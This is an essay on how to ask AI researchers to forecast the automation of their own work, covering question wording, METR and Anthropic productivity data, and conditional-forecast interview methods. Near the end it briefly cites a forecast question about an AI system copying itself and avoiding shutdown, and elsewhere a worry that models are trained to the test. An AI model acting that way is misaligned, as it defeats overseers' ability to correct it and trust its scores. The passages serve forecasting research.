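*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, posted on a discussion forum that November, objected that the slow scenario already contained a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, and make a song as good as a major label's. Some homes would have robots that could make coffee. The critic noted that Metaculus, a forecasting site, did not expect comparable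 household robots until mid-2032. The critic argued that respondents would treat the lowest scenario as the bottom of the reasonable range and adjust upward, and wanted that scenario to be one in which AI more or less stagnates.

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that respondents were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose "slow". The author thought the panel could understand this. More scenarios would have covered more possibilities, the author said, but made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some people had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

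The critic answered that expertise does not protect people from anchoring, and the experiments support this. But the critic conceded that nobody can measure the bias from one version of a question, so it is unclear whether anchoring affected this panel. If the institute had given a random half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI stagnates, the difference between the halves would have shown how much the list of scenarios affected the answers. It would not have shown which list was better, because Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people assign some probability to an extra option just because it is listed.

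Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI could complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the software part of the slow scenario no longer looks demanding. This progress does not settle the argument either, because the scenario could still have biased the answers of people who read it in 2025, even if it turns out to be realistic.

The critic later found a separate error that was easier to prove. In *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, the institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the panelists had estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not the probability of each scenario.

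Two panelists could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario and mean different things. One might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Only the second thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The critic said that treating both answers as the chance of rapid progress is like mistaking a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote for a 55% chance of winning.

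The institute asked for forecasts of a panel vote because no measurement will show which scenario best matches the world in 2030. The panel can vote then, and the institute can score and reward the forecasts. The author at first defended calling the answers probabilities, but agreed to add that they concerned the best match. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, which now said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It did not accept that the three scenarios were a mistake.

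The critic also cited a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave odds as "1 in X", next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. The author replied that this was a problem of measuring very low probabilities more than of wording in general. If that is right, the format should matter little to a researcher choosing between 30% and 60% for 2031, but it would matter for a three-month question, where many honest answers are close to zero.

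### What one date leaves open

Even an accurate probability for one date says little about when the event will happen. Take the researcher who gives a 20% chance of automation within five years, and suppose that the chance in each year, given that it has not happened yet, is constant. It must then be about 4.4% a year, and the chance of automation within *t* years is

1 − 0.8^(*t*/5).

This reaches 50% when *t* = 5 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, which is about 15.5 years.

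Now suppose instead that the chance rises in proportion to time, because AI keeps improving. It is 0.9% in the first year, 7.7% in the fifth and nearly 16% in the tenth. The chance within *t* years becomes

1 − 0.8^((*t*/5)²),

a curve that statisticians call a Weibull distribution with shape 2. It also gives 20% at five years but reaches 50% after about 8.8 years. Two researchers could therefore give the same answer about December 2031 while their median dates were almost seven years apart. A third might think that today's methods will either succeed soon or never, in which case her probability might never reach 50%.

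A second date narrows this down, and the best choice depends on the first answer:

| Chance within five years | Pattern | Within two years | Within ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Constant | 9% | 36% | 15.5 years |
| 20% | Rising | 4% | 59% | 8.8 years |
| 80% | Constant | 47% | 96% | 2.2 years |
| 80% | Rising | 23% | 99.8% | 3.3 years |

For a researcher who says 20%, a ten-year question separates the two patterns by 23 percentage points and a two-year question by only 5. For one who says 80%, the two-year question separates them by 24 points and the ten-year question barely separates them at all. Everyone should get the same dates, so the interviewer has to choose them before knowing the answers. For AI researchers in December 2026, many of whom may give high probabilities for 2031, December 2028 is the better second date, and it also allows a first score in two years.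 In a field where most researchers think automation by 2031 is unlikely, December 2036 would be more informative, although nobody could score it for ten years.

Asking about a second date adds a minute or two to the interview, and respondents may contradict themselves, for example by giving the later date a lower probability. In Gruetzemacher's survey, seven of the 164 completed forms had misordered forecasts, blanks or similar faults that made some answers unusable. An interviewer can point out a contradiction at once, which an online form may not do. The first answer may pull the second toward it, so asking about 2031 first keeps that answer comparable with other people's.

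If there are enough respondents, it is also worth giving a random half of them a fixed-probabilities question, because the difference between the halves shows how far the results depend on the wording. Each version then gets only half the answers, so its average is less precise. If individual probabilities typically differ from their average by about 30 percentage points, roughly the spread in the AI Impacts data, the average of 100 people has a margin of error of about 6 points, while the average of each group of 50 has a margin of about 8. With eight respondents, as in Owen's study, each group would have four people and a margin of about 30 points, large enough to hide almost any effect of wording.

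AI Impacts could split its sample because it had thousands of respondents, whom it paid roughly $100,000 in total. In a study of eight or even 25 people, the interviewer should ask everyone the fixed-years question, publish its exact wording, and compare the results only with answers to other fixed-years questions.

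## Defining a large fraction of daily work

Nobody can score the answers until the interviewer defines "a large fraction of your daily work", even if the question names a date and asks for a probability. Otherwise each respondent has to decide how much counts as large and whether to measure work by hours, number of tasks or value. They also have to decide whether "your work" means what they do today or what they will be doing in 2031, and whether to count a task when AI does only part of it.

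Suppose that the invented researcher who studies training data has the following 40-hour week in December 2026, and that AI takes over some of it by December 2031:

| Task | Hours a week in 2026 | Who does it in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the agents' code | 12 | AI alone |
| Making charts | 2 | AI alone |
| Writing up results | 2 | AI alone |
| Finding out why results came out strangely | 8 | AI, under her supervision |
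| Choosing experiments | 6 | The researcher |
| Meetings | 10 | The researcher |

AI alone does tasks that used to take 16 of her 40 hours, or 40%. That is a large fraction if the threshold is a third, but not if it is half. Adding the task that AI does under her supervision brings the total to 60%. By number of tasks, AI alone does half (three of six), but it would be two of five if she had listed charts as part of writing up. And if she thinks most of the value of her week comes from choosing experiments, AI has automated only a small fraction of her work by value. She could have predicted all of this in 2026 and still not known whether to answer yes or no.

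### Every task and every occupation

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, two definitions that sound nearly the same produced dates about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every task, and asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

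Machines should become able to do every task and every occupation at about the same time. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were also more than 60 years apart, and in the December 2024 survey they were 56 years apart. (The news report on that survey describes its date for occupations, 2098, as unchanged, so AI Impacts has presumably recalculated the earlier figure of 2116.) The 2023 forecasts also differed at nearer dates, reaching a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

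Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. It may be purely an effect of wording, but the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for a disaster. That seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because they would have had to expect science to stall for decades. Respondents asked about occupations had also first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have taken "occupations" to include more physical work, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although both groups were told to consider only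 feasibility.

Two of these explanations matter for interviews. Asking a researcher to go through her tasks before she makes a forecast is similar to what Grace and colleagues did with occupations, and may produce later dates. The forecast may also be better, but the interviewer should use the same order with everyone. The interviewer should also say whether the question is about what AI can do or what it is doing. People can observe what AI is doing, but that depends on budgets and company rules as well as the technology. A question about what AI can do avoids those influences, but then someone has to test the AI on the researcher's tasks.

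### How much, and of what

An interviewer can make "a large fraction" definite by replacing it with "at least half" or "at least 90%". But a single threshold doesn't show how uncertain a researcher is about the fraction. A researcher who is nearly sure that AI will do between 45% and 55% of her work will give about even odds for "at least half", and so will one who has no idea whether AI will do 5% or 95%. Asking for the chances of at least 20%, at least 50% and at least 90% would distinguish the two, but would require two more answers for each date.

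The interviewer can measure work in hours by asking about "tasks that take up at least half of your working hours". Other people can check hours later with a diary or tracking software. The main drawback is that a task's importance may have little to do with how long it takes, as with planning among Owen's participants. People also find it hard to divide up their time. Among the faulty answers METR found in its early 2026 survey of technical workers, the most common fault by far was an impossible division of working time, such as minimum shares that added up to 150% or more. An interviewer can correct this during the interview.

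The wording "at least half of the tasks on this list" doesn't require researchers to estimate hours, but the answer depends on how the list divides the work, as the charts in the invented week showed. It also counts a two-hour task the same as a twelve-hour one.

Value is the measure closest to what most forecasters want to know, but it is also the hardest for respondents to judge. The interviewer could ask whether the researcher would produce less than half as much value without AI. METR's survey is the best available evidence on how people answer such questions.

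### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI tools. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives their wording. For the first, respondents imagined that their team had to replace them with equally skilled people who had no AI, and METR asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" METR also asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of their current value they could deliver if AI tools became unavailable.

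The median answer to the speed question was 3x. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

METR had expected a gap between gains in speed and gains in value, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she worked 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters to her project, the value of her work has barely changed. METR was surprised that the gap in the survey was not larger.

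Respondents also gave inconsistent answers to different questions about value. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work, for example, should say that she could produce half as much value without it. The *Financial Times* reports that the question about what fraction they could produce without AI gave the lowest figures. An interviewer who asks about value therefore has to choose one wording and keep to it.

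One of the newsletter's two writers found it hard to judge the value of his own columns. He thought last month's work would have taken perhaps five more working days without AI, but that he would have spent two of those days on extras readers might not have missed.

METR asked respondents how much AI multiplied the value of their work, using the same question for three dates. The median estimates were 1.3x for March 2025 (from memory), 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027 (a forecast). At 2x, half the value of the work would be missing without AI. By that measure, AI already accounted for half the value of the median respondent's work in March 2026, even if it completed no task alone. A researcher who defines "a large fraction" by value could reasonably say that AI has already automated a large fraction of daily work.

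The sample limits how far these figures apply to anyone else. METR recruited mostly through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each.

The answers may also be too high. In METR's trial in early 2025, people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two value questions. It could see public work by only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

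### Today's work or the work of 2031

In the invented week, the researcher's 2031 tasks might include directing dozens of agents, which she does not do today. METR (2026) explains why the interviewer's choice of base year for the tasks matters. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. If AI halves the time each piece of code takes and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

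The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. The old tasks understate it because they leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, and the new tasks overstate it because they include work that was not worth doing when it took longer. The gap between the figures grows as AI speeds up work more. In another of METR's examples, a piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones.

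To measure the fraction against today's work, an interviewer can ask about "the tasks you spent time on in November 2026". This gives a fixed list that someone can check in 2031, but it leaves out new work, so AI could take over every task on the list while the researcher stays just as busy. To measure it against future work, the interviewer can ask about "everything that you and your AI systems produce in December 2031". That includes new work, but respondents have to guess what it will be, and thousands of trivial tasks done by agents could make the automated share enormous.

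Using current hours as the base also causes a problem when interviewers repeat the question. The invented researcher's agents already write nearly all her code, so writing code takes none of her hours and does not count. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of researchers' remaining work every year, and each year's survey asks how much of the work they were still doing a year earlier AI has taken over. Every survey will report 20%, although after five years AI will be doing 67% of the original work. Interviewers who plan to repeat the question should keep the list of tasks from the first round.

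### Partial automation and the task list

The simplest way to exclude partial automation is to count a task only if AI does all of it. For an interviewer who wants to include some of it, Epoch AI's scale offers a choice of cut-off points, and Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results for August 2026:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work at this level or above |
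|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | – |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | – |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives | – |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Over 90% |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

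Depending on the cut-off, AI had automated nearly all of the company's research and development, about a quarter of it, or none. A strict cut-off misses large changes in how people work, because a task stays below level 5 even if a person only approves the result. With a loose cut-off, the answer for many AI researchers is already yes, so the question is no longer about the future.

Anthropic rated its work using internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI judge AI's work is risky.

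A task list makes all these definitions easier to apply. The researcher marks the tasks she does, estimates her weekly hours on each, and says what level she expects AI to reach on it by 2031. The interviewer can then calculate the fraction of her work she expects to be automated, by hours or by number of tasks, with any cut-off. Her forecasts are best guesses, so the interviewer still has to ask for a probability.

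An interviewer asking AI researchers about their daily work can choose between the tasks in the O*NET database and the list that Epoch AI published in June 2026. O*NET covers the whole economy, so an interviewer could also use it to compare chemists with accountants. But its closest entry to AI researcher has only 15 tasks, all broad. Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of research at a leading AI company. The category for running things, for example, has separate sections for monitoring training runs, keeping computing clusters working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times.

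Broadly defined tasks can make AI's effect look bigger than it is. METR makes this criticism of Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found people regularly using Claude for about 11% of O*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time spent on those tasks by 80%. But someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph may have saved 80% of the time on that paragraph, while the matching O*NET task also includes translating legal documents and scientific works, where the saving could be much smaller. A finer task list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even a task as narrow as "monitoring training runs" includes easy and hard cases.

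Epoch AI compiled its list by reading earlier work and brainstorming. It calls the list a first attempt and the ratings quite subjective, and it expects to have missed some tasks. AI may also create new tasks and make others unnecessary. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems may share information in other ways. Future AI might even make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, and a list of human tasks would then miss most of what was happening.

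Going through sixty tasks would also take up much of a one-hour interview. The interviewer can save time by having the researcher pick the ten or so that fill most of her week and add any that are missing.

### From hours to output

Suppose that AI takes over 60% of a researcher's hours, as in the invented week if the supervised task counts, and that its work costs her no time at all. A week's work that used to take her 40 hours now takes 16. In 40 hours she can therefore do 40/16 = 2.5 times as much, provided that AI keeps up and she does the same mix of work as before. However fast the AI is, she can't do more than that, because the tasks she still does herself take up all her time. In general, if AI takes over a fraction *f* of the hours, output rises at most

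1 / (1 − *f*) times.

If instructing the AI and checking its work take a quarter of the time it saves, she loses 6 of the 24 hours saved. The old week's work then takes 22 hours, and her output rises to 40/22, or about 1.8 times, its previous level. If instructing and checking take a fraction *c* of the saved time, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − *f*(1 − *c*)).

| Hours automated | Output if checking takes no time | Output if checking takes a quarter of the saved time |
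|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.6x |
| 60% | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| 80% | 5x | 2.5x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.1x |

The interviewer's choice of threshold therefore matters more at the top of the range. If checking takes no time, automating 60% of the work instead of 50% adds half of the original output, while automating 90% instead of 80% adds five times the original output. Checking time also matters more at the top. If checking always takes a quarter of the time saved, output can never exceed four times the original, even when AI does everything else.

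The quarter is only an illustration, but checking does seem to add substantial work. The *Financial Times* describes a report by Faros, a software development platform, based on data from 22,000 developers. The report found that AI had increased the amount of code they wrote, but every later stage, such as review and testing, took substantially longer. Failures in live software were three times as common as they were where developers used little AI.

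New tasks can raise output above the limit in the formula, because a researcher may do more of whatever AI has made cheap. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half their time and that AI had not sped up anything else. If researchers always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their output could not even have doubled. Kwa instead used a standard economic model in which more code can partly make up for less of other things. In this model, output rises by

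8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The exponent is the share of time that coding took. The result would be lower if the extra code is wordier or less useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have made a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa settled on about 2.5. Low-value extras may be common. An internal Anthropic survey, cited by METR in a study of its own staff's AI use, found that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

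AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, progress is about 1.7 times as fast when researchers produce 2.5 times as much, and about 1.4 times as fast when they produce 1.8 times as much. To double the pace, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much. AI would then have to take over 72% of their hours if checking its work took no time, or 95% if checking took a quarter of the time saved.

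Anthropic's recent figures also suggest that individual gains overstate the effect on the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it. METR examined the company's data and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain would nearly quadruple the pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the staff figure as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

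### A wording that settles all four points

Hours are the best unit for a study of AI researchers, because respondents can estimate them during the interview and someone can check them later. Using the tasks of November 2026 as the base gives everyone a fixed list, although the forecast will then miss new work. Half of the hours is a reasonable threshold for "a large fraction", and an interviewer with time to spare can repeat the question with 90%.

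Partial automation needs a limit that people can measure. One option is to count a task only if instructing and checking the AI takes less than a tenth of the time that the task used to take. A person can then still approve the result, but AI that needs an hour of checking for every two hours it saves does not count. With that limit, a researcher for whom AI has taken over exactly half of the hours could produce between 1.8 and 2 times as much of the same mix of work. The interviewer can read out the question after the researcher has listed her tasks and their hours:

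> Look at the tasks you spent time on in November 2026, including checking AI's work. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that on 31 December 2031 AI will be doing tasks that took at least half of those hours? Count a task only if AI normally completes it, and people spend less than a tenth as long instructing and checking the AI as you spent on the task in 2026. Do not count tasks that AI only helps people do faster, or tasks that nobody needs any more. Ignore new kinds of work. If you have changed jobs by then, answer for the people who do your present job.

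## Asking which tasks would change the researcher's view

After a researcher has said whether their work will be automated within five years, the interviewer asks which tasks would change that answer if AI did them. It is easy to get a useless reply, because the researcher may describe a task too vaguely for anyone to tell whether AI has done it, or name one that AI is very unlikely ever to do.

### The procedure

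An invented colleague of the researcher who studies training data gives a 20% chance that by 31 December 2031 AI will be doing tasks that took at least half of his hours in November 2026. The interviewer writes this number down before they discuss any tasks, because talking about what AI might do could change it.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed published instructions for the rest of the interview. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) and asked them which events would most change their forecasts of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The same steps can be used to ask researchers about automation, although extinction is remote from anyone's daily work. For instance, if a respondent is reluctant to give a first number, the interviewer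 can say that a rough one will do. But the interviewer should not accept "high, if companies keep spending", because the first forecast has to allow for the chance that they stop.

Next she asks the respondent to name tasks in his own words: "What could you see AI do before the end of 2031 that would change your 20% the most?" He lists ideas for about five minutes while she stays quiet. Then she reads the list back and he picks the best one. She also tells him each task should have at least a 10% chance of happening. Even with that rule, interviewees in the extinction study tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. If his first forecast had been 90%, she would ask mainly about failures that would lower it.

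The colleague says that AI would have to "debug its own research". The interviewer asks what the AI would be given, what it would have to hand back, how long it could take and how often it would have to be right. They settle on a test in which an AI agent is given a surprising result and his group's code and records, and has to find the cause within a week without help. It would have to succeed in at least eight cases out of ten, with people later confirming the cause.

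To test the wording, she can give it to two people who don't know him and have them judge invented cases separately. In one case, the agent might be right seven times out of ten, and in another, somebody might give it a hint on the third day. If the two judges disagree, the wording needs more work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a similar rule for splitting a forecast into smaller questions. The people who answer the smaller questions can't talk to whoever wrote them and don't know the main question, so the wording has to define every term.

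Drafting these questions takes longer than most interviews allow. The institute left most of it to a team of question writers, who worked from the interview notes and could send the result to the interviewee for comment. In a study of researchers' own work, the interviewer can use a rough version during the interview, then send the final wording and ask whether the researcher would still give the same numbers.

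She then asks how likely AI is to do the task before the anchor date, and the colleague says 30%. The institute's interviewers didn't routinely ask for this probability and later wished they had. Last, she asks for his forecast of automation if AI does the task by then, which is 50%, and for his forecast if it doesn't.

McCaslin and colleagues allowed 15 to 20 minutes for the first event and 10 to 15 for each later one, and often ran out of time in an hour. An interviewer who has already gone through a list of daily tasks probably has time to discuss at most two tasks that would change the researcher's view.

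### Checking the numbers and ranking the tasks

The colleague's four probabilities have to fit together. Let A be the event in the main forecast and T the event that AI does the task by the date. P(A|T) is the probability of A on the supposition that T happens. Automation must come either with the task or without it, so

P(A) = P(A|T)P(T) + P(A|not T)P(not T).

His answers so far are P(A) = 0.20, P(T) = 0.30 and P(A|T) = 0.50. The chance that both T and A happen is 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, which leaves a 0.05 chance of automation without AI doing the task. The chance that AI doesn't do the task is 0.70, so P(A|not T) must be 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07.

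If he says 15% when asked, his answers imply an overall chance of 25.5%. The interviewer should then show him this figure and ask which number he wants to change. He may decide his first forecast was too low. She keeps both forecasts, because other respondents also gave their first ones before discussing tasks.

The rule also limits P(A|T) to P(A)/P(T), which is 67% here. If he had said 80%, he would have given automation together with the task a 24% chance, more than the 20% he gave automation overall. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The institute's forecasters often made this mistake at first, and its survey software prompted them to revise. The institute asked only for P(A|T) and calculated P(A|not T) from the rule. This saves a question, but it hides smaller inconsistencies such as the colleague's 15%.

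The expected shift shows how far he should expect his forecast to move, on average, when he learns whether AI has done the task:

P(T)|P(A|T) − P(A)| + P(not T)|P(A|not T) − P(A)|

The outer bars around each difference mean its size, regardless of whether the forecast rises or falls. For the colleague, the result is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.13, or 0.18. The two halves of the sum are always equal, because someone with consistent forecasts can't expect their forecast to rise or fall on average, so the interviewer can work out the first half and double it.

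| Task | Chance that AI does it | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cause of a surprising result within a week | 30% | 50% | 7% | 18 points |
| Runs a research group for a year without any people | 2% | 95% | 18% | 3 points |
| Beats the human score on a test that AI has nearly mastered | 95% | 21% | 1% | 2 points |

Seeing an AI run a research group would almost completely convince the researcher, but he will very probably never see it, and not seeing it tells him little. He already expects AI to pass the test, so a pass would hardly change his view. A failure would change it a lot, so the test is worth watching only for signs that progress has stalled.

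The largest expected shift any task could have is 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32, which is the expected shift from learning the answer to the main question. On these numbers, the expected shift from the week-long search is more than half of that.

The expected shift is easy to explain to a respondent, but it makes every event look unimportant when the first forecast is close to zero. Many of the institute's respondents gave extinction a chance well below 1%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. They reported each event's score as a percentage of the respondent's highest possible score. On their scale, the week-long search scores about 22% and running a research group about 5.5%. The search still ranks higher, but the more dramatic task of running a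 research group now scores a quarter as much as the search instead of a sixth.

Both measures depend on people being able to make conditional forecasts, and McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether such forecasts are accurate. They also found little experimental evidence on how best to ask for these forecasts. The results are more trustworthy for ranking one respondent's tasks than for predicting exactly how much their view will change.

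### Open questions first, prepared tasks second

An interviewer can also choose tasks in advance, as Owen did with his sparse-attention and debugging tests. She can word prepared tasks carefully and use them to compare respondents. Open questions bring out tasks she would not have thought of. She should ask the open question first, because once a respondent has seen a list, she can't find out what he would have said without it. If there is time, she can then show everyone the same three or four prepared tasks in random order.

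Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment. The best indirect evidence comes from how the institute used its interviews. Its writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions whose answers someone could eventually check. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question. The institute then chose a few for a slower survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. It had the superforecasters rate 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

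Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. This comparison favors the interviews, because people who write for forecasting websites usually want interesting questions rather than ones that would change a forecast about extinction. Still, the interviews did produce new ideas. A member of the institute's team looked at 31 ideas about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and found that existing questions mostly or wholly covered only two.

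The averages also depended heavily on individual respondents. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or accessing their money. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, but it scored 25% for one of the eight respondents and about 0.5% on average for the other seven. That one respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

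People who stand in for respondents can also choose questions badly. To pick questions for a group of experts worried about AI, the institute relied on colleagues who knew the experts' views well. As a check, it also included a couple of randomly chosen low-rated questions. One of these, about AI buying goods and services by itself, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. An interviewer who prepares tasks by guessing what researchers care about may do no better, so tasks that earlier respondents named are a safer source.

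### The METR pilot: prepared tasks and a forecast of acceleration

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about which test results would persuade people that AI was about to speed up its own development. The survey used only conditions prepared in advance. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a related field, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR says the eight don't represent AI experts in general.

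For the main forecast, about a threefold acceleration, participants gave the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines bigger computers with better methods. Its growth between an old model and a new one is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the new model using the old model's methods, if they had about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. For example, if the new model used twice the computing power, and its methods needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

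The definition is demanding. If effective compute had grown tenfold every year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold, and a threefold acceleration would mean another millionfold in two years. Nobody can measure this growth directly either. Models from different years may differ too much for any one benchmark to compare them, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge how much economic value each model has.

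Participants first gave this probability without any condition. They then gave it again on the supposition that various things had happened by 2027.

| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench's day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
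| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Divided, with some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat it by 2027. The 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) had similar expectations, giving a median date of 31 March 2027 for a threshold slightly higher than the pilot's 1.4. One participant in the pilot also suspected that companies would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally, so a high score might not reflect broader skill.

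The month-long projects mattered much more, but almost entirely to the superforecasters. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. That is true if AI succeeds, since the gap between the groups' medians falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but the gap may well grow if AI fails.

Suppose both groups had given success a 30% chance. By the consistency rule, failure would lower the experts' forecast to 19.8% and the superforecasters' to 3.7%, a gap of about 16 points. The average gap, weighted by the chances of success and failure, would still be 12 points. (Group medians need not follow the rule exactly, but they are close enough to illustrate the point.) In general, two people can expect a task's result to bring their forecasts closer together only if they also disagree about how likely AI is to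 do the task. An interviewer who hopes to resolve a dispute between researchers should therefore look for tasks to which they give very different probabilities.

Participants also forecast four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. When participants supposed that AI progress was three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the gap remained. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that such AI would soon transform energy use or cause disasters because they expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder both.

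METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of hundreds or more, so with eight or ten people in a group, one or two different recruits could have changed a median considerably.

### How much disagreement single events explained

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's earlier search for events that would bring opponents closer together. In April and May 2023, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics debated whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on moderated video calls, where they summarised each other's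 views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers chose about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions and collected forecasts that took about ten minutes each. They worded four of the 33 questions more carefully and gave participants about an hour for each. They looked for a large expected change in the forecasts and set aside events they call red flags, which would change someone's mind completely but will almost certainly not happen. AI running a research group alone for a year would be a red flag for the invented colleague.

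One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The debate itself changed forecasts little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited governments' and the public's reaction to AI that spring, which was unrelated to the debate.

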